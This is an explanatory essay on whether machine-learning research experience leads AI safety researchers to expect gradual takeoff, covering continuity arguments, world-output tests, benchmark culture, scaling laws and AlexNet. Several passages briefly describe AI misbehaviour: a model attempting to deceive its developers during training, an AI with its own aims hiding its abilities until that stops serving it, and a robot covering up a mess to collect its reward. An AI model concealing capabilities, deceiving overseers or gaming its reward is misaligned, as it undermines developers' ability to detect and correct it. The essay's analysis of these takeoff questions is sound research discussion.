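# Machine-learning training and the expectation of smooth AI progress

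## The claim, the two groups of researchers and the meaning of "smooth"

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, "takeoff" means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers have long disagreed about how gradual this transition will be. Some expect AI to pass through every level in between, so that weak versions of each ability appear before strong ones. Others expect a long period of limited systems, followed by a sudden jump to one far more capable than the rest.

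The disagreement roughly follows professional background. Many of those who worked on AI risk before about 2015 came from mathematics, philosophy and the rationalist community, a loose movement that formed around blogs on reasoning and judgement. Many of them expected the jump. Many later arrivals had learned to do research by building and testing machine-learning systems, which improve by adjusting to data. Progress in that work tends to look like a curve. The loss, a number that measures a model's errors, falls during training. Scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems, rise from year to year, and most papers add a little to earlier ones. The claim is that people who spent their early careers working with such curves came to expect the same kind of progress from AI in general, and brought that expectation to AI safety.

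This claim is about what caused people's beliefs, and much of its support comes from participants' accounts of themselves and guesses about their opponents. It is also easy to misstate, because "smooth" has several meanings in the debate and the two groups overlap.

### Continuity and speed

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit contrasts a true step, a function that equals 0 up to some point and 1 from there on, with a curve that is extremely steep but unbroken. An example of the second is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). With k set to 1,000, it climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 over a stretch of x less than 0.01 wide, and on most graphs it would look just like a step. Yet however large k becomes, the curve still passes through one quarter, one half and three quarters. Continuity in this sense means that a capability passes through the intermediate levels, however briefly.

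The intermediate levels matter to Kulveit because real systems would occupy them. Suppose developers test a model throughout its training for signs that it can deceive them. If ability rises continuously, the model will at some stage try to deceive them and do it badly, and the developers can stop training and study it. If ability rises in a step, no such model exists, and what the developers learned from the harmless systems before the step may not apply to the dangerous one after it.

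In reply, one reader imagined a new learning algorithm that takes a day to reach the level of a preschooler and a second day to reach superintelligence. That rise is continuous by the definition, but the reader doubted that it would bring any of the promised benefits. Kulveit answered that such an algorithm would probably have capable forerunners, and that a developer with fast enough oversight could still halt the training at about human level. This answer works only if the developer is watching and wants to stop. Continuity therefore makes a warning possible, but whether anyone can use it depends largely on the speed of progress.

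Gradualists, the people who expect a continuous rise, often use the older term "slow takeoff", which obscures this distinction because it suggests a long wait. The LessWrong writer Raemon objected to the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). If AI improves continuously, fairly good systems can help to build better ones early on, and the whole process may take less calendar time than one in which AI contributes little to AI research until the end. Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by comparing takeoff to the face of Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. He was describing a gradualist model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman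 systems follow within another year.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what the curve plots. Alexander's earlier essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives a made-up example in which an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same.

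Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sharp takeoff, does not dispute that someone will be able to draw a smooth curve afterwards, but he denies that it will be one people cared about at the time or could have picked out in advance. Kulveit replies that some unimportant measures will jump however AI develops, and that the dispute is about the measures that matter. Kulveit also notes that the leap in computer Go made by DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much less abrupt when plotted against learning effort instead of the date. A claim that AI progress is smooth is therefore vague unless it specifies both the quantity measured and the horizontal axis.

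### A test in terms of world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became the leading gradualist, proposed a test to make the question precise. The test is whether there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Christiano expected that there would, reasoning that people usually manage a slightly worse version of a thing before the thing itself.

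A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a doubling in one year means 100 percent. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Alexander notes, which is just under 3 percent a year. The test is therefore whether the world will spend several years growing at six or seven times its present rate before growth becomes more extreme. The word "complete" is essential because any four-year stretch that contains a one-year doubling will itself show at least a doubling, provided the economy does not shrink in the other three years. The slower period therefore has to finish before the faster one starts. By Alexander's account, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

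The test is attractive because output is public and hard to argue with. But it measures economic impact, while a benchmark measures skill, and one can change without the other. Yudkowsky gave two ways this might happen. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, which would delay the economic growth. An AI system with its own aims could also hide its abilities until hiding them no longer served those aims. In both cases, output could stay near its old trend and then jump, so the world would fail Christiano's test even though every underlying ability had improved smoothly. Conversely, ability might jump while slow adoption by firms spreads the economic effects over a decade.

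Machine-learning researchers routinely study curves of error and skill. To forecast world output from these curves, they also need a belief about how skill turns into economic effect, which training runs don't provide. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano placed the disagreement here, and thought the two sides differ mostly about what will happen before anyone builds very powerful AI, in particular how useful the weaker systems will be.

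### Who came to the field, and when

The idea of a sudden jump is older than modern machine learning. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea in 1993 as the "technological singularity". Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

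In 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected change over decades, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson was therefore a prominent gradualist in the early circle, though he argued from economic history rather than loss curves. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a wide readership in 2014.

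By then the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and had made mathematics central to its work. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013) gives a practical reason: any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, whether or not they share MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours of its appearance. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, described the plan as turning philosophical puzzles into mathematical ones, with the engineering to follow. MIRI's *2013 in Review* records only 227 serious applications to its workshops between June and December 2013. MIRI judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. These people were all skilled with proofs, and the work did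 not require them to train a model.

The two groups had already begun to meet. In October 2013, MIRI discussed its strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, and it later published the conversation (MIRI, 2014). It introduced the three as fellow members of the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Steinhardt and Amodei soon co-wrote the paper that gave machine-learning researchers their own agenda.

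The larger change came with a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Conn's *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, puts attendance at about 80 and says that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. People from both sides signed the open letter that came out of the meeting. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind alongside Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Elon Musk then gave $10 million, and the institute awarded about $7 million in research grants to 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applications. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in August 2016, among the research groups that AI researchers themselves founded.

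*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (June 2016), set out five problems that machine-learning researchers could start to work on with existing methods, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from covering up a mess to collect its reward. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They acknowledged MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", noted that neither had focused much on modern machine learning, and said their own interest was in studying practical problems empirically. They also thought that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats the 2016 paper as the point when Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns became a technical programme. Safety teams grew at OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic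 started in 2021, with Amodei and Chris Olah among its founders, and from the same year the MATS programme paired newcomers with established researchers.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese's model implies that there were about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A reader who was there at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high, because the model assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. If the reader's figure is right, the researchers of 2015 could make up at most about one in twenty of the technical staff in 2025, even if none had left.

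The field's research topics have also changed. In McAleese's list, the organisations still active in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents that MIRI pursued, employ eight people in total. Most of the other organisations work on language models, the inner workings of trained networks, or other experimental questions. But the list sorts organisations by topic and does not record what their staff studied, so any estimate of the share of ML-trained researchers in the field is an inference. Some researchers are also hard to classify. Christiano trained in theoretical computer science and worked with MIRI on mathematical problems before co-writing *Concrete Problems*, and a grant from the Puerto Rico programme supported his part in that paper.

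### One community or two?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field forms and passes on its beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping movements have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its findings on close-knit networks, common jargon and the risk of a monoculture.

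Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and then takes a job building language models. They regard this as close to a real and common path. It makes beliefs about takeoff hard to trace to machine-learning training, because the student has met Bostrom's arguments before running a serious experiment and keeps reading the forums afterwards. If that student ends up a gradualist, the cause may be the loss curves, Christiano's essays, or friends. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community develops and maintains itself, so they don't compare the expectations of people with different training. But their study does give good reason to doubt that the training shapes anyone's expectations on its own.

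### What the claim requires

The claim holds only if training in machine learning leads people to expect smooth progress. That depends on what researchers see in their work. They see average loss fall steadily, but they also see runs fail outright and methods suddenly start to work, and it is not obvious which of these influences their expectations more.

The claim also requires trainees to apply the lesson to the future of AI. Someone can know from long experience that loss falls predictably and still think this has no bearing on how an AI system would behave once it could do AI research, or on world output. Evidence for this step would have to connect the experience with the forecast, for instance through the reasons researchers give for what they expect.

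They must also be people who would have believed otherwise without the training. Those who already found gradual change plausible may have been more inclined to choose an experimental field. People who entered after 2015 also saw the same systems appear and read the same arguments, whatever their degree. Kulveit suspects that intuitions about continuity come from how people do mathematics, which would mean they formed before any machine-learning course. A survey that found more gradualists among ML-trained researchers would fit these explanations as well as it fits the claim. To separate them, researchers could compare the same people's expectations before and after training, or compare people who differ in little besides their training.

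## What benchmarks, loss curves and research papers teach

### The common task method

Most applied machine-learning research follows the common task method, in which researchers work on the same problem and compare their scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric that scores results by a fixed formula, and a public leaderboard that ranks them. In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and the metric is the share of evaluation images that a program labels correctly. Researchers may use the training images however they like but should not train on the evaluation images, so a high score ought to mean that the program can read digits it has not seen before.

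Benchmarking began as a way for a funder to check on a field it had stopped trusting. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of relying on glamour and deceit, and they lost most of their funding. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, returned to the subject in 1985 with a small budget and new terms. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods. The first competition, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, which surprised everyone involved. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based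 one decisively.

Similar competitions spread to computer vision and other areas, and academic conferences began to run their own. According to Koch and Peterson, a top score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. A doctoral student can therefore follow a fairly definite routine of taking the best published model, changing a component, training the new version and running it on the evaluation set. If accuracy rises from, say, 84.1 to 84.6 percent, the student prints the new number in bold at the bottom of a table of earlier results and has the core of a paper, and the next student starts from the improved model.

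Researchers choose metrics to suit this routine. They value metrics that detect small improvements, because they can only keep and build on gains they can see. Most prefer automatic scores because human judges are slower, more expensive and less consistent. The feedback also seems to be enjoyable. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) repeats the linguist Mark Liberman's observation that speech researchers who had objected to their funders' grading were soon grading themselves as often as they could. Liberman called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Someone who repeats it several hundred times before finishing a doctorate will have experienced progress mostly as small increases in a score.

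### Research on benchmark culture

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily the field relies on a few datasets. They analysed 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research, covering 133 task communities, such as image generation researchers. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Here it is 0 if papers use all the available datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. By their formula, a community with only two datasets would also score 0.60 if one accounted for 80 percent of uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions made up more than half of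 all uses.

When thousands of papers reuse the same test, their results form one long record of comparable scores that a newcomer can take in at a glance. But Koch and colleagues counted datasets and did not ask researchers what they expected of AI. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch said the work could not establish whether concentration on a few datasets had distorted scientific progress.

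Koch and Peterson studied how researchers think about their work, using 45 interviews, archives, and 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They argue that benchmarks encourage caution, since the safest way to get a top score is to adjust the current best system. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance. The improvement might shrink, the scientist said, "but at least you are guaranteed". This is fairly direct evidence that some people in the field treated continued improvement as something they could plan around. However, the evidence concerns the next few points on a benchmark, and Koch and Peterson chose many of their interviewees for their roles in the field's history, so it is hard to know how common the attitude was.

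Campolo suggests that benchmark culture encourages people to expect the present pattern to continue. When the best systems approach the maximum score on a test, researchers build a harder test with more "headroom", and models resume their steady, small improvements. Campolo calls this "extrapolation". This is the closest this literature comes to the claim about ML-trained researchers, but Campolo offers it as a hypothesis for others to develop and did not measure anyone's expectations.

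Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) investigates why benchmarks have worked at all, given that researchers broke the statistical rules for using them by posting evaluation sets on the internet, when statisticians had advised keeping them locked away. In an article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but scores do not. Researchers tested the rankings with ImageNot, a dataset built to be as unlike the image benchmark ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the well-known ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models finished in the same order.

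This finding helps anyone comparing two models to see which is better. It is less useful to someone who expects smooth progress, because smoothness depends on the gaps between scores. Five models might rank in the same order on two datasets but have evenly spaced scores on one and a large gap between the third and fourth models on the other. Hardt adds that even the rankings are less reliable for language models. Some models have been trained on more material resembling the test than others have, and on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

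Some of the small steps may not be improvements. Trosten points out in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* that researchers typically judge a new method on a single training run. Results vary with the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting state and the order in which it sees the data, and *Position* (2026) notes that this variation can exceed the gains that papers report. This noise pushes a leaderboard's record up over time, because the record keeps only the best result. Suppose a thousand teams submit equally good models with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and chance typically moves each result by half a point. The record would be about 80.8 percent after ten entries, 81.3 after a hundred and 81.6 after a thousand. These increases would look like small advances, although no team had improved on any other.

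### Loss curves and scaling laws

Researchers may update a benchmark table a few times a year, but they can see the loss curve whenever a model is training. Each training step for a language model goes roughly as follows. The model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program then computes the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.30, and 20 percent gives 1.61. Finally, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly billions of them, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next batch. If all goes well, the plotted loss falls steeply at first and then slowly for the rest of the run.

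Part of this smoothness comes from how researchers train models and plot the loss. They keep each adjustment to the model small because large ones tend to wreck the training. Each plotted value is also an average over thousands of predictions or more, and researchers often smooth the curve further before they look at it. A model's skills may not improve as evenly as its loss.

Practitioners also see training that is not smooth. Some runs never start learning, and in others the loss falls for days and then shoots up. Koch and Peterson write that getting a large network to train can take intuition, trial and error, and potentially thousands of false starts. Published figures normally come from runs that worked, so people who train models know more about sudden failure than people who only read the papers.

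A scaling law extends the curve from one model to many. Researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power, record the final loss of each, and fit a formula to the results. The best-known early examples for language models came in 2020 from a group that included several physicists. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the resulting loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect model. The term aC^(−b) is the reducible part. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

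If b = 0.05, multiplying C by ten multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11 percent. In a made-up example where E is 1.70 and the reducible part starts at 1.00, three tenfold increases take the total loss from 2.70 to 2.59, 2.49 and then 2.41. The drops get smaller, but because the reducible part always falls by the same proportion, it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and it is very tempting to extrapolate that line.

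The same formula can look discouraging, because with b = 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, told Koch and Peterson that the field had been getting diminishing returns for years. He estimated that training budgets had gone from $1 million to $100 million, while the models had become perhaps twice as good. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a scaling law shows dependable progress or a method nearing its limits.

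A smooth formula always gives a smooth fitted curve, so the curve's shape is little evidence of regular progress. Better evidence is how close the measured points fall to the curve and, above all, whether a larger model trained later reaches the loss it predicted. A successful forecast of this kind is a much stronger reason to expect regularity than a rising leaderboard. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts the tendency of more computing power to improve performance among the regularities in deep learning that allow prediction, but warns that such predictions typically hold only in closely related settings.

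The horizontal axis is also computing power, not time. Loss falls smoothly from year to year only if developers increase computing power smoothly. If a company went straight from one model to another trained with a thousand times the computing power, the reducible loss would drop by 29 percent in a single release, as the formula predicts, and the public would see a jump.

### What the graphs leave out

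A benchmark is useful only while current systems score between its floor and its ceiling. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25 percent, and the test cannot rank systems if they all score about 25 percent or all score 99. Researchers therefore prefer tasks on which current systems do moderately well, which favours tasks on which progress is slow. If systems take eight years to go from guessing to near-perfect answers on one task, that task will produce eight years of results and many papers. A task on which they make the same progress between one release and the next will produce two points, which few people will ever plot. Someone who learned about progress from published curves would have seen many tasks with slow progress and hardly any with fast progress, whatever their true proportions.

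Some benchmark designers try to counter this tendency by publishing tests that nearly every current system fails, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles from 2019. A sudden rise in scores on such a test would at least be recorded.

Researchers also drop tests that have become too easy. Koch and colleagues mention Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that its creators introduced because they thought MNIST was overused and no longer hard enough. Similarly, the harder SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. When a new test replaces an old one, the leading score drops from near the maximum to somewhere in the middle, then starts rising again. The two tests have no common scale, so a reader who sees one continuous rise across them has assumed a connection between the scores.

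Even the surviving curves do not all rise smoothly. Ott and colleagues (2022), whose work Campolo cites, sorted the histories of top benchmark scores into three patterns: continuous growth, saturation or stagnation, and stagnation followed by growth. The last pattern fits the view that progress comes suddenly.

Failed work usually doesn't appear on a graph. If researchers pursue an approach for fifteen years before it beats the best score, the leaderboard shows only the eventual success. Secret work is missing too. Koch and Peterson note that leading companies such as OpenAI submit their papers for publication only occasionally. Secrecy can make progress look more sudden or more gradual than it was. A company might improve a system in small steps for a year and release it once, or make an abrupt advance in private and release it in stages.

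A curve of top scores also joins systems that have little in common. One method may produce the top scores for several years until a new one overtakes it, and most of the specialised knowledge behind the old method then loses its value. This can look like an ordinary step on the graph, but it is a sudden break for people who built their careers on the old method.

### AlexNet

In the best-known case of a neglected method overtaking the rest, the graph of results shows a very large step. From 2010, teams competed each year to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and made an error if none was right. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network. This is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths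 of the connections. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the competition would have recorded no progress in 2012.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, defines a large discontinuity as a jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet fell short of that. The analysis uses the 16.4 percent error rate that AlexNet's team achieved with only the training images the organisers supplied. The lower figure of 15.3 percent came from a version trained on extra images.

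The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell 2.4 points, from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet lowered it another 9.4 points the next year. That was nearly four years of progress at the earlier rate, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. But a fall from 50 to 49 percent is probably easier than a fall from 2 to 1, so AI Impacts also measured progress by the logarithm of the error rate and by its reciprocal. By those measures, the jump was four years and six years respectively.

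This is weaker evidence for continuity than it may appear. The trend before AlexNet rests on two competitions, and AI Impacts says its shape is ambiguous. No entry could have met the ten-year standard on the raw error rate, because by the same arithmetic even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been just under ten years ahead of the trend. The analysis does show that AlexNet brought several years of progress at once on all three measures.

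Researchers noticed the jump immediately. Koch and Peterson's count of papers shows research on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, surging in 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of a new paradigm. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that minds started to change only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. Koch and Peterson also argue that leaderboards let researchers tell routine gains from major innovations. Researchers used to small improvements therefore had a ready way to recognise a large one. Nearly everyone who trained in machine learning after 2012 learned that the modern field began with that jump, which counts against the idea that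 their education left them unaware that jumps happen.

It may still have taught them to see jumps as the result of gradual buildup. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was size: AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and LeNet had 10,000. Graphics chips and a dataset of more than a million labelled images made the larger size practical. Researchers had already shown in the late 2000s that such chips could greatly speed up training. A gradualist can fairly say that the ingredients had been building up for years and that the error rate was the wrong thing to watch. Someone who expects sudden change can reply that people were in fact watching the error rate, and it gave them no warning.

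The winning error rate in later competitions fell to about 12 percent in 2013, 7 percent in 2014 and under 4 percent in 2015. AlexNet had cut the previous year's best error rate by 36 percent, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut it by more than 40 percent. Proportionally, progress became faster in 2012 and stayed faster for several years, so a student who first saw the graph in 2015 could reasonably have read 2012 as a bend in the curve.

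## The view that research experience is good evidence for gradual progress

Some gradualists think their experience doing machine-learning research is good evidence that AI progress will be gradual. They say they have watched the field advance for years through many modest improvements and ever more computing power. They usually add that weaker systems will show the same faults as stronger ones, so developers will have time to fix those faults before building anything capable of causing a catastrophe.

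AI Impacts recorded several versions of this view in August and September 2019, when it interviewed people chosen for their relative optimism about AI. They included Christiano, Hanson, and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, who were then doctoral students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. All four expected gradual progress, but because of how they were chosen, their agreement doesn't show how common the view was. Their reasons are more informative, and only some came from machine learning.

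### What researchers saw in their own work

Gleave drew on machine learning most directly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he argued that the case for a jump depends on a sudden insight, and that AI had not advanced that way. He had seen an accumulation of "lots of bags of tricks and a lot of compute" (computing power). He also didn't think anyone could suddenly find a large unused supply of computing power, because well-funded organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it and designing their own chips. The only exception he allowed was that AI might advance suddenly if funding dried up for some years while hardware kept improving, and the money then came back.

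Gleave also knew that a system's performance can jump in the middle of training, and he thought this was probably the best argument for discontinuity. He still expected such jumps to matter little, because developers would already have trained other systems that were almost as capable. This is plausible if the jump happens at a scale developers have used before, since earlier finished models would already have made it. It is less reassuring if the jump happens only at a scale nobody has tried, because no earlier model would have reached it.

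AI Impacts reports in its summary of the interview that Gleave considered discontinuous progress "extremely unlikely". In the transcript, he put it more mildly, saying that he did not expect a discontinuity and saw little reason for one. He also thought very fast exponential growth was plausible.

Gleave was also surprised by OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It used a standard learning algorithm that he had not expected to work on such a complex game, but it worked once OpenAI supplied enough computing power. This made him somewhat more open to the idea that AI might not need a deep new insight. Still, he believed that deep learning had slowed since 2012 and 2013, and he put the chance that small variations on existing techniques would lead to human-level AI at 10 to 20 percent. His research experience had made him fairly confident that progress would be gradual, but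 much less sure how far existing methods would go.

Leaders of the large AI companies cite longer experience. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the company came to believe around 2017 that computing power drives progress, "after seeing consistent returns to scaling across multiple research projects". The projects covered systems that learn by playing against themselves, robotics, and early language models. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use. This account is close to the causal story behind the claim about ML-trained researchers.

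However, the lesson was about the value of computing power, and someone can accept it without believing that every ability will pass through all the intermediate levels. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps" at least as large as those since 2023, and acknowledges that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI. Pachocki also notes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A researcher who relies on the available curves may therefore misjudge progress in the abilities that are hard to measure.

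Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, explicitly infers future progress from past progress. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that the exponential rise in AI ability is "not certain" to continue but has "a decade-long track record". If it does continue, he thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei has also told an interviewer that he has seen a "smooth exponential" throughout his career, in which nothing seems to happen for a long time, then a few things do, and then "it goes crazy". He therefore expects continuous progress that includes a period most people will find abrupt.

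These statements directly link watching curves to expecting more of the same. They are also recollections by executives whose companies have staked enormous sums on the trend. Researchers who bet on scale in projects where it did not help are less likely to end up running a laboratory, so the executives who recall steady returns are a selected group.

### Many small advances

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, reached a similar view mainly from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. He points out that highly cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field. Research likewise finds that most innovation consists of "lots of little things". He gives the historical example of locomotives.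 Their best speed or energy efficiency has not improved perfectly smoothly since about 1800, but the largest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement.

Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away and depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year. The chance of it arriving next year is then one in 200, which Hanson agrees would be high enough to justify preparing now. If AI instead needs a great many small advances, he expects the wait to vary by only about 10 percent either way.

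A simple model gives the same figures. If AI needs n advances, one after another, and each takes 200/n years on average but arrives at random, the total wait averages 200 years with a standard deviation of

200/√n years

The standard deviation is 200 years with one advance and 20 years with 100 advances, and the second figure matches Hanson's 10 percent. The chance of success within five years falls from about 2.5 percent with one advance to practically zero with 100. AI Impacts' *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* concludes that if progress is not lumpy, people should expect a lot of warning before AI arrives.

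The model shows how much the date can vary, but its 200-year average is an assumption. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because experienced AI researchers did not think they were close. Shah, who also expected gradual progress, gave it roughly even odds of arriving within two decades. Another weakness of the citation data is that they measure how much other researchers used a paper, and a rarely cited paper can still supply the last piece that makes a machine work.

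Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He also said he could change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. By default, he expected future AI progress to resemble past progress in computer science and other technologies.

Gleave and Hanson used different evidence but described AI progress in very similar terms, Gleave as "bags of tricks" and Hanson as "little things". Their agreement gives the view some independent support, but it also shows that people can reach it without machine-learning training. Asya Bergal, who conducted the interviews for AI Impacts, noticed that much of the interviewees' reasoning did not depend on technical knowledge of AI safety. She suggested that economists or sociologists might be better judges of some of it, including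 the claim that AI advances through many small things.

### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano defended gradual progress on different grounds. Discussing his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* with readers, he described Hanson as a central example of a slow-takeoff proponent, but considered Hanson's claims about AI being messy and having many parts irrelevant to the conclusion. He thought they distracted from the best argument, which concerns what competing developers will do. It has four steps:

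1. For most things that people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build.
2. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version would be almost as valuable to them.
3. Someone will therefore build the slightly worse version first.
4. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power.

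Christiano concludes that AI will already have changed the world radically before anyone builds the most capable systems. For AI to jump suddenly in capability, developers would have to overlook a product that is easier to build and worth an enormous amount of money. That can happen in a neglected field, but it is less plausible as more companies compete.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzee brains resemble human brains in many ways, yet only humans build power stations, which suggests that a modest change in a mind can produce a huge change in what it can do. Christiano answered that evolution did not select for skill with technology, and that a trait can change very quickly when the process shaping it is optimizing for something else. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise much more steadily. He accepted one reader's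 summary that developers have to trade some qualities against others, such as generality against speed, and that the best achievable combination will probably improve gradually.

Machine-learning experience can support parts of this argument. Researchers know that many teams work on the same problems, and they have often seen weaker systems come before stronger ones. But none of the four steps involves loss, benchmarks or neural networks. The same reasoning would apply to ships or medicines, and an economist could accept it without training a model. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) records that Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and was working on OpenAI's safety team by the time of the interviews, so he knew the field well, but his argument did not depend on loss curves.

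The argument also depends on conditions that may not last. If a secret project had a method unknown to its competitors, they could not build the slightly worse version first. The fourth step is more contentious because a small difference in design may make a large difference in effect, which is Yudkowsky's central objection. Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that weaker systems will arrive before stronger ones, not how long before.

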